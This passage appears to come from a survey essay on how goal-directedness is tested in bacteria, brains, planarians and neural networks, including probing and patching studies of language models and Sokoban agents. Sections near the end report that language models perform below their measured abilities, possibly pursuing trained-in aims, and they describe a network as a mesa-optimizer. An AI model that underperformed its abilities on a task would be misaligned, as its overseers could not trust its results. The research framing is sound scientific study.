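The tests of Orseau and of MacDermott measure how well a formal model fits a system. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from this that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. But the result needn't be merely a matter of opinion, because once researchers have agreed on the variables, the possible goals and the environments, the score depends on what the system does, and they should all get the same one.

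Researchers have to make those choices, and a bad choice can make a score meaningless. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system that behaves without randomness gets the highest possible score if the goal can be to perform its own actions. A clock, for example, would get the highest score for the goal of moving its hands exactly as it does. Leaving out a variable can instead make an agent fail to count as one. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues describe a Mr Jones, who waters his lawn to keep it green. If his sprinkler breaks, he no longer counts as an agent in a model that includes only the sprinkler and the grass, although he can still walk round his garden.

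Kenton and colleagues' test comes closer to finding something in the system itself. Whether a mouse changes its policy when the ice changes is a fact about the mouse, and an experimenter can discover this without comparing models. Such a change in policy is also better evidence of a goal than a good fit in one environment, since a policy can fit a goal by accident. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their measure has this weakness, and suggest that calculating it under deliberate changes to the environment might help to separate real goals from accidental fits.

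Even many such experiments may not identify a single goal. Arghal and colleagues note that behaviour can identify one in principle, but only under strong assumptions, for example that the system pursues its goal perfectly and equally well in every new environment. They think language models are unlikely to meet these conditions. In the simpler case of the dot on the grid, if someone moves the target a hundred times and the dot follows every time, its steps depend on where the target is. But "it wants to reach the target" and "it has a rule for stepping towards the target" predict the same steps, so watching the dot can't show whether anything inside it represents the target as a goal.

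## Experiments on cells, neurons and brains

Biologists can remove a part of a living thing and see what changes. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is the clearest case because researchers can trace nearly every step from the food outside the cell to how it swims.

### From receptor to motor

Berg (1988), in *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis*, describes how a bacterial cell swims by rotating about six thin filaments. When the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a "run", which lasts about 1 second on average. When motors turn clockwise, the filaments work against each other and the cell "tumbles" for about 0.1 seconds. It then runs again in a roughly random direction.

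According to Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, food lengthens the runs in four steps:

1. An attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, binds to receptors on the cell.
2. The receptors then make an enzyme called CheA less active.
3. CheA attaches phosphate to a small protein called CheY, so less CheY now carries phosphate.
4. CheY with phosphate makes the motors turn clockwise. With less of it around, the cell tumbles less often.

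The cell responds to a rise in attractant concentration over time, and nothing in this chain indicates which way the food is. Berg recounts a 1974 experiment in which an enzyme produced attractant evenly throughout a solution. Runs became longer in every direction, although no direction was better than any other. A rise in concentration usually means that the cell is swimming towards food, but in this solution the concentration rose wherever the cell swam.

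To detect a rise in concentration, the cell has to compare the present with the past. Researchers tethered cells to glass by a single filament, so that the motor spun the whole cell, and gave them a very short pulse of aspartate. The cells turned anticlockwise more than usual for about 1 second, then less than usual for about 3 seconds, and the two effects were equal in size. The cell therefore compares the concentration over the last second with that over the three seconds before it, and a steady concentration makes no difference. In mutants without the enzymes CheR and CheB, the later decrease disappeared.

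### Exact adaptation

If the attractant rises and stays high, the cell tumbles less for a while and then returns to its original rate. This is called exact adaptation. Without it, a cell in rich surroundings would hardly tumble at all and couldn't detect a further rise.

CheR and CheB produce the adaptation by adding and removing methyl groups, small chemical tags that make the receptors more active. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, assume that CheR adds tags at a constant rate, while CheB removes them only from active receptors. In a simple version of their model, the number of tags changes at this rate:

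R − B × A / (K + A)

The number of tags is steady when A = K × R / (B − R). Here A is the receptors' activity, R is the rate at which CheR adds tags, B is the fastest rate at which CheB can remove them, and K is the activity at which CheB works at half that rate. The concentration of attractant doesn't appear in the formula, so the activity always returns to the same level.

For example, if R is 1, B is 3 and K is 2, the steady activity is 1. Suppose a dose of attractant halves the activity to 0.5. CheB then removes tags at a rate of 0.6, while CheR still adds them at a rate of 1. Tags build up and make the receptors more active until the activity is 1 again. If the cell made twice as much CheR, the steady activity would be 4, but the activity would still return to 4 after each dose.

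Uri Alon and colleagues tested this in 1999. Biocircuits gives results for bacteria with between about 0.4 and 5.7 times the normal amount of CheR. After a large dose of attractant, the cells with the least CheR took 22 minutes to adapt, and those with the most took 1 minute. Their usual tumbling rates ranged from 0.19 to 0.65 tumbles per second. But in every group the rate returned to within about 20% of where it started. Cells with no CheR didn't tumble at all.

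The adaptation is not always exact. In *Precision and kinetics of adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis*, Meir, Jakovljevic and colleagues measured a loss of precision at fairly low concentrations of one attractant. But the feedback explanation doesn't require exact adaptation, because the model also predicts small errors when its assumptions hold only roughly.

Engineers call this arrangement integral feedback control, as Yi, Huang and colleagues point out in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*. The tags act as a running total of past errors, so the correction continues until the error is gone. The cell's target is the activity at which two reaction rates match, rather than a setting like the one on a thermostat's dial.

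That target also has nothing to do with food. If negative feedback gives a system a goal, this loop's goal is a steady level of receptor activity, which it could maintain in a dish with nothing to eat. The cell reaches food only because the loop works with the receptors, the motors and the random turns. Lecuit's *Cellular Motility* reproduces two tracks from 1972 that show what happens without the turns, which a cell needs in order to steer. A normal cell made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds, while a mutant swam faster but made a single run in 7.2 seconds.

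Berg describes a computer simulation that used only the rule for runs and tumbles, plus random jostling by the water. The simulated cells drifted up the gradient at about 8% of their swimming speed and looked like "a bloodhound following a scent". This is strong evidence that chemistry alone can produce goal-directed behaviour without any part having the goal of finding food.

The goal can still explain something. Berg also asks why the cell compares concentrations over a few seconds and not over a minute. The jostling can turn the cell by 90° within 10 seconds, so older information would be about a direction it is no longer swimming in. This explains the timing by its purpose. The chemistry explains how the cell keeps to that timing, and natural selection presumably explains how it came to do so.

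The cell also tumbles when nothing outside it has changed. Berg notes that the signal determines how likely a motor is to switch direction, but not when it switches. This is not evidence of a first cause, because collisions between molecules could determine the timing.

### Do dopamine cells predict?

Scientists often describe neurons as predicting things, but they rarely describe CheY that way. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared a model of learning with recordings from dopamine cells in monkeys. The monkeys saw a light or heard a sound shortly before they got a drop of juice. At first the cells fired when the juice arrived. After training, they fired at the signal instead. If the juice didn't come, the cells fired less than normal when it was due.

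The model learns from its *prediction error*, which is the reward received now, plus the reward it now expects, minus the reward it expected a moment ago. If the juice is worth 1, and we ignore the model's small discount for delay, a trained monkey's errors are as follows:

| Event | Prediction error | Dopamine cells |
|---|---|---|
| The signal comes without warning | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | Fire more |
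| The juice comes as expected | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | No change |
| The juice doesn't come | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Fire less |

The fit is impressive, and Figdor thinks this kind of evidence could justify using psychological words for parts of a brain. Figdor notes that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who developed the model, suggested from the start that it might apply to groups of neurons as well as to whole animals.

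But even if we take the model literally, a dopamine cell signals only the error in a prediction, and the prediction comes from elsewhere. In 2015, Neir Eshel and colleagues found one source of the prediction in mice. When they used light to activate certain neighbouring cells, the dopamine cells responded less to a surprise reward, as if the mouse had expected it. The neighbours inhibit the dopamine cells, which amounts to subtracting the expected reward. Like the comparer in the maze program, a dopamine cell can signal an error without having the goal of getting juice.

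A good fit also doesn't show that the cells' firing causes learning, as the model says it does. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested this in 2013. If rats already know that one signal means sugar water, they normally learn little about a second signal presented with the first, because the sugar water is no surprise. When the researchers stimulated the rats' dopamine cells as the sugar water arrived, the rats did learn about the second signal, as they would after a prediction error.

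The psychological description is still open to dispute. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued in 2022 that dopamine in mice better fits a model in which the brain looks back from a reward to learn what tends to come before it. If this model and a forward-looking one can both explain many of the same recordings, those recordings alone don't show which description is right.

### Do neurons decide?

In 2002 Jamie Roitman and Michael Shadlen searched monkeys' brains for the build-up of evidence that the drift-diffusion model describes. The monkeys watched a cloud of moving dots, some of which moved together, and looked in the direction they thought those dots were going. In a region of the parietal cortex called LIP, cells associated with the chosen direction fired faster and faster. Their firing rose more steeply when more dots moved together, but it reached about the same level just before the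 monkey moved its eyes.

The curves were averages over many trials, so their close resemblance to evidence reaching a threshold could be misleading. If a cell jumps suddenly from slow to fast firing at a different time in each trial, the average will also rise smoothly. Kenneth Latimer and colleagues reported in 2015 that jumps explained the firing of about three-quarters of the LIP cells they studied better than a gradual rise did. Natalie Steinemann and colleagues later recorded from many LIP cells at once, and reported in 2024 that the combined activity did drift as the model predicts, even in single trials. So the model may fit a group of cells better than it fits any one of them.

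A more serious problem is that the monkeys may not have needed these cells. In 2016 Leor Katz and colleagues used a drug to silence part of LIP, and the monkeys judged the dots almost as well as before. Silencing an area that responds to visual motion made them much worse. This shows that cells' activity can closely track a decision even when the cells aren't necessary for it. It doesn't prove that LIP normally plays no part, because other areas may have taken over from it.

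To show that some cells decide, researchers would at least need to find that the cells' activity depends on the evidence and that changing that activity changes the choice. Even then, "decide" would mean that the cells turn evidence into one of two outcomes. The monkey, not the cells, would have looked left in order to get a reward.

### Flatworms with two heads

Planarians are flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a piece. If someone cuts off a worm's head and tail, the trunk normally grows a new head at the front and a new tail at the back. Regeneration can start from many different pieces and stops when the body is complete, so it is goal-directed in the ordinary sense. Michael Levin's group at Tufts University wanted to know what determines the shape at which it stops.

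In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues put freshly cut worm trunks in octanol for up to three days. Octanol blocks the small channels through which neighbouring cells exchange charged particles. The worms then regrew in plain water, and the researchers cut them again weeks later, long after the drug had gone.

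| Worms | Treatment after cutting | What grew |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Octanol | 25% had two heads, 72% looked normal |
| Two-headed | Plain water | 100% had two heads |
| Normal-looking, from the octanol group | Plain water | 23% had two heads |
| Two-headed | A drug that increases the voltage across cell membranes | 34% had one head |

The third row is the most surprising, because these worms had seemed unaffected. Their tails had the usual tail genes switched on and the usual distribution of dividing cells. But a voltage-sensitive dye had shown that, in the worms that later grew two heads, the tail was electrically more like a head. Worms also kept growing one head through at least four more rounds of cutting after the second drug had returned them to one head.

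Levin's group concludes that the voltage pattern stores a "target morphology", the shape at which growth stops. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* says such patterns store "rough anatomical setpoints", and *On Having No Head* compares regeneration to the goal-seeking behaviour a brain produces. On this reading, the octanol changed the tissue's goal without changing its genes.

The plain mechanistic reading is that the voltage at each wound just pushes the tissue towards growing a head or a tail. According to *An insight into planarian regeneration*, planarians grow a head at any wound if researchers silence *β-catenin-1*, a gene in a signalling system that controls where heads and tails form. Perhaps voltage acts through this system. Durant, Bischof and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Early Bioelectric Signals*, found that reducing the voltage at the wounds in the first 3 hours changed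 gene activity by the sixth hour and led to two-headed worms. If the voltage pattern can hold itself in more than one stable state, as a light switch can, a brief change in voltage could have a permanent effect without any stored picture of a worm.

Several details of the experiment fit a switch better than a target. A normal-looking worm that may grow two heads after the next cut keeps its tail until then. If its tissues were working towards a two-headed shape, we might expect them to start growing the second head without a cut. Levin's group could answer that the target guides the tissues only after an injury. But the outcome also varies by chance, and two neighbouring pieces of the same worm can grow into different body plans. This looks more like a switch stuck near the middle than a clear target.

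The evidence about voltage also has gaps. The dye reached only the outermost layers of cells, and the published comparison concentrated on worms that later grew two heads, so it doesn't show how well voltage predicts which worms will grow them. Octanol may do more than change voltages. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* notes that the channels octanol blocks also carry other small molecules. The drug that restored one head is better evidence that voltage matters, because it works differently from octanol.

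A better test of the two readings would give the tissue a problem its ancestors never faced. Researchers could impose a voltage pattern for an unusual shape, perhaps with a head on one side, and then disturb the growth halfway by moving tissue or blocking one of the usual signals. If the tissue reached the new shape by another route and stopped there, something in it would have to track the difference between the present shape and the target. If it could produce only heads and tails at wounds, and went wrong whenever the usual signals failed, a switch would be enough to explain its growth. The first result would support Levin, but the target would still work through efficient causes, as a thermostat's setting does.

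### Libet's clock

Benjamin Libet studied movements that seem to start from within, unlike a flatworm's regrowth, which starts with a cut. In his 1983 experiment, people watched a spot circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds and flexed a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it. Afterwards they said where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the *readiness potential*, a slow electrical change that comes before voluntary movements.

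When people hadn't planned the movement in advance, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before they moved. On average, they reported that the urge to move came about 200 milliseconds before the movement. Libet concluded that the brain starts such a movement about a third of a second before the person is aware of wanting to make it, though he thought the person could still veto it.

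The reported times are the less reliable half of this comparison. In 2009 William Banks and Eve Isham played people a beep just after they pressed a button. The later the beep, the later people said they had decided to press, even though they had already decided before it sounded. People seem to judge when they made a decision partly from what happens afterwards.

Recordings from inside the brain avoid some of the problems with scalp electrodes. In 2011 Itzhak Fried and colleagues recorded single neurons in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. A computer could use the activity of 256 neurons in one part of the frontal lobe to predict a coming movement with over 80% accuracy, 700 milliseconds before the time when patients said they felt the urge to move. So brain activity changes before the reported urge, but this doesn't show that the early change is a decision.

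### Schurger's drifting noise

Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed in 2012 that the early part of the readiness potential isn't a decision at all. In their model, activity in the brain drifts up and down at random, and the person moves when it happens to cross a threshold. At each moment the activity x changes by:

push − leak × x + noise

The push is weak and comes from the instruction to move at some point. If the push is 0.1 and the leak is 0.5, the activity hovers around 0.2. With a threshold of 0.3, the push alone would never produce a movement, but noise will eventually raise the activity to the threshold.

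On this model, the slow rise comes from how researchers average their recordings. They line the trials up at the moment of movement, so every stretch they average ends with the activity reaching the threshold. Averaging a share's price over the weeks before each record high would also show a rise towards the end, even if the price moved at random. If the model is right, the brain commits to moving only when the activity crosses the threshold, which may be close to when people report the urge.

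To test the model, Schurger and colleagues interrupted people with a click while they were waiting to move, and asked them to press a button as fast as possible. If the activity is always drifting, it should sometimes be near the threshold when the click comes, and people should respond faster at those times. The fastest responses followed a slow change like the readiness potential, and the slowest did not. This fits the model, but perhaps people responded quickly when they were already preparing to move.

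Later tests have given mixed results:

- Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016) had a computer detect the readiness potential and tell people to stop. People could still cancel the movement until about 200 milliseconds before it. The early signal therefore doesn't commit anyone to moving, which fits Schurger's model.
- Uri Maoz and colleagues (2019) had people choose between charities. When the choice made no difference to what the charities received, there was a clear readiness potential. When it decided which charity got the money, there was little or none. Libet's findings may therefore not apply to decisions that people have reasons for.
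- Eoin Travers and colleagues (2020), including Schurger, searched for similar slow changes when people were *not* about to move. They found little sign of them, although a drifting signal should produce some. Single recordings from the scalp are very noisy, so smaller drifts could have gone unnoticed.
- Nima Khalighinejad and colleagues (2018) found that brain activity varied less from trial to trial as a self-chosen movement approached, and that this happened less before a movement on cue. They could explain this with a version of Schurger's model in which the noise shrinks, but something must then be shrinking it.

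The model still explains well how a slow average can appear without an early decision. But the last two results suggest that noise may not be the whole explanation, and that some preparation may be specific to voluntary movement.

### What a timing could show about a first cause

If Libet was right about the order of events, his result would refute the claim that the conscious urge comes first in the sequence that leads to the movement. It wouldn't refute Chisholm's version of agent causation, because his agent causes a brain event without needing to know about it. Someone who holds this view could say that the agent caused the start of the readiness potential or the crossing of the threshold.

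The noise in Schurger's model isn't a first cause either. In the equation, the activity at each moment depends partly on the activity just before it. The noise term stands for whatever the model leaves out, such as signals from other neurons, and these presumably have causes of their own. Before the clock started, the participants had also agreed to move, so the experimenter's request was one of the causes of their movements.

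A clock can show that one event came before another, but not whether the earlier event determined the later one. Researchers could find that out only by running van Inwagen's replays on a real brain, which nobody can do.

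## Experiments on the insides of artificial agents

Researchers can run an artificial network from the same state as often as they like, and can read or change any number inside it before each run. This makes it easier to find out whether some part of the network has a goal or the parts only hold information that the whole network uses to reach one.

### Reading and replacing activations

When a neural network receives an input, each layer calculates a list of numbers, called *activations*, and passes them to the next layer. Activations change with the input, unlike the network's *weights*, which stay the same after training. A language model has activations for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. In GPT-OSS-20B, the model used in the maze experiments, each layer produces 2,880 activations per token.

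A *probe* is a small program that researchers train to read information from a network's activations. To find out whether a network represents walls, for example, they run the network on many grids, record its activations, and train the probe to predict from them which cells are walls. Then they test the probe on new grids. A linear probe only multiplies each activation by a fixed amount and adds up the results. A nonlinear probe can combine activations in more complicated ways, so it can find information that a linear probe misses, but it may also compute something that the network never computed.

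A successful probe shows that a network contains the information, but not that the network uses it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, although counting in twos takes no planning.

*Patching* tests whether information inside a network affects its output. Researchers run the network on two different inputs, copy some activations from the second run into the same place in the first, and see whether the output changes. Probing differs from patching much as recording from the monkeys' LIP cells differs from silencing them.

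### A useless key

Arghal and colleagues made 300 grids, ten for each combination of five sizes and six densities of walls, and ran the model ten times on each. The share of moves that were best moves fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% with no inner walls to 67% in the most maze-like grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests the model wasn't relying on a habit such as usually going right, though such a habit could go unnoticed if it helped on as many grids as it hurt.

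In other grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal in all 100 attempts. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another set of grids, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67% of attempts. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress, as in many games.

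The 75% is less impressive than it sounds, because only about 3% of the moves in those grids were wrong, and some of those would have headed towards the key by chance. The grids with two routes are better evidence that the key exerts a pull, since a model unaffected by the key might be expected to take either route about equally often. But the pull may not be a second goal. Researchers could test whether it is by putting a wall in front of the key and seeing whether the model goes round it.

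### The map in the activations

Arghal and colleagues next looked for a map of the grid inside the model. They gave a probe the coordinates of one cell and the model's activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had begun to reason. The probe classified that cell as wall, open space, the goal or the model's own position. Repeating this for every cell produced a decoded map. On grids of 11 by 11 cells, a nonlinear probe classified 75.7% of cells correctly, its best result, while a linear probe classified 39.1% correctly.

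The decoded maps were blurred. The probe often marked several neighbouring cells as the goal, and it missed many walls. But its best estimate of the goal's position was off by less than two steps on average, even on the largest grids.

The researchers then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were best moves on that map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. The model may therefore have made some of its mistakes because it had a poor map rather than because it lacked the goal. For example, if its map showed the goal one column too far to the left, a model trying to reach the goal would go too far left.

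However, the real grid explains the moves slightly better than the decoded map does, since about 87% of them were best moves there. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61% and 87% were right in the real grid, depending on its size. The model apparently had better information than the probe recovered. The text of the grid was still available to it while it reasoned, after the researchers had decoded the map. Chance also matters, because a grid often has two equally good moves, and a move that is wrong in the real grid can easily be right on an imprecise map.

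Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves from its activations. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. For sequences of five moves or more, the probe did better with the activations from before the reasoning. With these, it got the first five moves right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get about 0.1%, but that is a weak baseline because short routes often go straight for several cells. The accuracy of the decoded maps also fell after reasoning, from about 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the information in the activations away from the layout and the longer route and towards the next move.

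### What patching changed

To test whether this information affected the model's moves, Arghal and colleagues made pairs of small grids that differed only in the position of the goal or of the model, and that had no best move in common. They then copied activations from one grid's run into the other's. Doing this in a single layer did not change the model's move in any of 456 runs. The move changed only when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, and only at the grid tokens or the token just before the answer. In a control where both grids had the same best move, the model's move stayed the same in all 144 runs.

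So the researchers could read a map from layer 15 but could not steer the model by replacing what was in that layer. They think the information is spread over many layers. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026) offers some support for this. As another language model worked through a coding task, its later layers came to depend on more and more of the earlier ones.

Replacing every layer's activations for the grid is almost the same as showing the model the other grid. The successful patches therefore confirm that the activations determine the move, which nobody doubted, but they do not show that the model chooses its move using the map the probe decoded.

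### Ability that goes unused

A model that makes a bad move may be unable to find a better one, or it may not be using the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these possibilities without looking inside the model. They objected that earlier formal measures confuse pursuing a goal with being good at reaching it. Their own measure compares what a model does with what it could do:

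goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were typically out by several per cent. The researchers asked the model only to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers it would build if it estimated heights equally well in the tower task. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated towers average 17 cm, and the model's own towers average 16 cm, the model's score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5.

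Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before moving on. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed well below its abilities.

These models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date, but the method is still useful. A low score can have more than one explanation. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have given the models other aims, such as keeping their answers short. A model that measures each block once may be consistently pursuing such an aim.

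Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found information inside GPT-OSS-20B that the model did not use. They put the model in a single maze with a key and a locked door, and recorded 3,194 decisions. In three cases they describe, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

To measure failures of this kind, Okcu and colleagues used probes to estimate the position the model represented as its own, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. They then calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move from the estimated position. The average loss fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after it, even though the probes located the model less accurately after reasoning. Reasoning therefore seemed to improve how the model used information about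 its position more than it improved that information. But the inferred values are a poor guide to the model's preferences, since they predicted only 29% of moves before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for guessing.

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it answer at once. The move it chose typically stopped changing about halfway through, well before the written reasoning stated a final choice. When the researchers swapped in reasoning text from a different decision, the model's answer followed the new text. Editing its activations during the reasoning gave them much less control over the answer.

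This may help explain why patching a single layer failed. If the model writes down where the goal is as it reasons, it can still get that information from the text when one layer is patched. It would then rely partly on what it had written, and no single layer would contain everything that guides it.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

Researchers have been much more successful at changing the plans of smaller networks. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Two teams studied networks of the same design, with three layers that each run three times before every move. The networks learned by trial and error, and nobody gave them a model of the game to plan with.

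Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained linear probes on the agent's network to predict, for each square, whether a box would leave it and in which direction. The predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets, and the routes became more accurate when the network had to wait five steps before moving. In some levels the network dropped a route that led nowhere and found a longer one, which looks like evaluation.

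Bush and colleagues then changed the network's plans. In 200 levels with a short route and a long route to the boxes, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. The network took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they changed. With random patterns of similar size, it did so in 28% to 34% of cases. Making the network push a box along a longer route worked less often, in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

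The researchers counted an attempt as a success only if the network still solved the level. Successful attempts therefore changed the route without changing the goal, which is good evidence that the plan the researchers found is a means to the goal and not the goal itself.

Selective changes of this kind are the evidence needed to claim that a network stores its goals and beliefs in separate places. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) applies the same standard to programs that watch an agent and predict where it is heading. Such a program may predict the agent's goals accurately without having separate parts for the agent's beliefs and desires. To show that it has them, researchers must alter one part and find that the predictions change as they would if the agent had a different belief or desire.

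#### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how such a network plans. Its activations form layers of grids, called channels, with one number for each square of the level. In some channels, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right, and other channels do the same for left, up and down. The network builds a route as follows:

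1. It puts high numbers next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Certain weights extend each path square by square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target.
3. Obstacles add negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. Where two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

When the researchers wiped what the 59 route channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Writing into the channels directly changed the network's next move in 86% of cases for box routes and 53% for the agent's own route, compared with 83% and 21% for the earlier probes. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had drawn partly on activations that accompanied the plan but did not cause the move.

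This network is a good place to look for a part with a goal because so many of its parts are visible. The weights that extend a path do the same thing in every level, wherever the targets are. The suppression in step 4 favours the larger of two numbers, like the comparer in the route-finding program. The channels hold pieces of a route, as a sheet of paper might. When someone blocks the first route to a target, the whole network finds another, but none of these parts does.

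Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a *mesa-optimizer*, a system that has learned to pursue a goal through its own internal reasoning. Its preference for short routes is especially hard to locate in any one part of the network. Training penalised every step, but the numbers in the route channels don't reflect a route's length. The preference comes from the timing of the whole process, in which a short route usually wins because it connects the box to the target sooner and then suppresses the alternatives.

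### Rhymes chosen in advance

A language model writes one token at a time, but experiments suggest it can choose a rhyme before it reaches the end of the line. In 2025, researchers studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Hanna and Ameisen, activations for the word "rabbit" controlled the rhyme. When the researchers changed activations of this kind, the model changed both the last word and the words leading up to it.

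Hanna and Ameisen argue that planning requires a representation that both causes a later word and shapes the words before it so that the later word fits. They tested this on Qwen-3 models with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only because "accountant" comes after it. The version with 14 billion weights usually got this right. When the researchers switched off its activations for the planned word, it became less likely to write "an".

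The same models planned much less when writing couplets. They often choose a rhyme early but rarely write towards it. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the activations for a different rhyme, the larger models switched to it about 40% of the time, but the rest of the new line led up to the new rhyme no better than the original line had.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a sharp difference between reading a rhyme and using it. In the largest models of three families, probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break, before the second line began. Ma and Rui then took pairs of first lines that differed in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and patched activations from one into the other. The table gives the share of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when they patched every layer at once:

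| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma model relied on the information at the line break. The others took the rhyme from the last word of the first line, and the readable copy at the line break made almost no difference to what they wrote. In the largest Gemma model, five *attention heads*, components that carry information from one token to another, accounted for about 90% of the effect. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of lines, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between the models is very wide.

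*What's the plan?*, which uses a simpler method on many models, also reports that researchers can change a rhyme by altering activations in advance. According to Ma and Rui, this worked at the last word of the first line in most of those models.

Even where a planned word does causal work, the activations that represent it need not have a goal. Hanna and Ameisen note that the ones for "accountant" seem simply to represent that word, whether or not the model is planning to write it. They are like the setting on a thermostat, which affects where the temperature ends up but does nothing by itself to bring it there. (Whether they are about accountants in their own right is a separate question.)

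### Why the mechanism matters

There is reason to look inside a system even when the intentional stance already predicts what it does. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who later worked on Everitt's study, explained why in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), an essay by jbkjr. Shah mostly agreed with the essay that calling something an agent means that the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour. But people have checked those predictions only in situations they have observed, and arguments that AI could cause human extinction are about situations nobody has observed. Past success does not explain why the predictions would still hold there. Shah wrote that we need something else to explain that, such as details of the mechanism, trends across systems, or an analysis of what training tends to produce.

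jbkjr replied that we could require an intentional description to work in new situations as well. To find one that does, however, we would want it to match the causes that actually produce the behaviour, as closely as possible. Shah agreed with this.

For example, "it wants to reach the goal square by the shortest route" describes GPT-OSS-20B well in the easier mazes, but a reader couldn't predict from that description that a useless key will draw the model off course.

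Taufeeque and colleagues used their knowledge of the Sokoban network's mechanism to control it in two ways that nobody could have worked out just from knowing that its goal is to put boxes on targets. They had discovered that the network chooses shorter routes because those connect sooner, and they used this to make it take the longer of two routes. They also knew which weights extend a path. When they multiplied those weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40 by 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards.

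## Whether the goals and meanings of artificial systems are their own

The Sokoban network finds another route when something blocks the first, so it is goal-directed in the ordinary sense. But people chose the game and rewarded the network for putting boxes on targets, so perhaps the goal is theirs and the network only carries it out.

A similar question arises about meaning. A shopping list is about milk only because somebody uses it that way, so its intentionality is *derived*. The thought that we need milk doesn't seem to depend on anybody reading it, so philosophers call its intentionality *original* or *intrinsic*. Some also distinguish original agency, where a system's goals are its own, from derived agency, where the system only serves someone else's goals.

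### The argument from design

Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*, a set of course notes, describes a paranoid survivalist called Ted. He rigs up a gun with strings and pulleys so that it fires at anyone who opens his door. If it kills the postman, Ted is the killer. Later he builds an armed robot that recognises faces and adds people to its list of friends when it sees him chatting with them. A substitute postman arrives, and the robot, working exactly as Ted designed it, shoots. According to the notes, nothing important has changed. We would scrap the robot to prevent more deaths, but we would send Ted to a secure hospital. The general argument is:

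1. An agent must have original agency.
2. Anything that somebody designed and programmed has only derived agency.
3. Whatever has only derived agency lacks original agency.
4. Every machine has a designer and a program.
5. So no machine is an agent.

Bruiger holds that a program's commands belong to the programmer. In *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, Bruiger (2021) extends this view to intelligence, arguing that an AI system's intelligence belongs to its creators unless the system is an artificial organism.

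In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa gives the example of an app that monitors mental health. The app may learn for itself which messages are warning signs and set itself the sub-goal of getting a user to call a helpline, but its designers chose the overall goal of improving the user's well-being. Popa accepts that such a system has a kind of agency, but not moral agency, and attributes responsibility for its failures to people.

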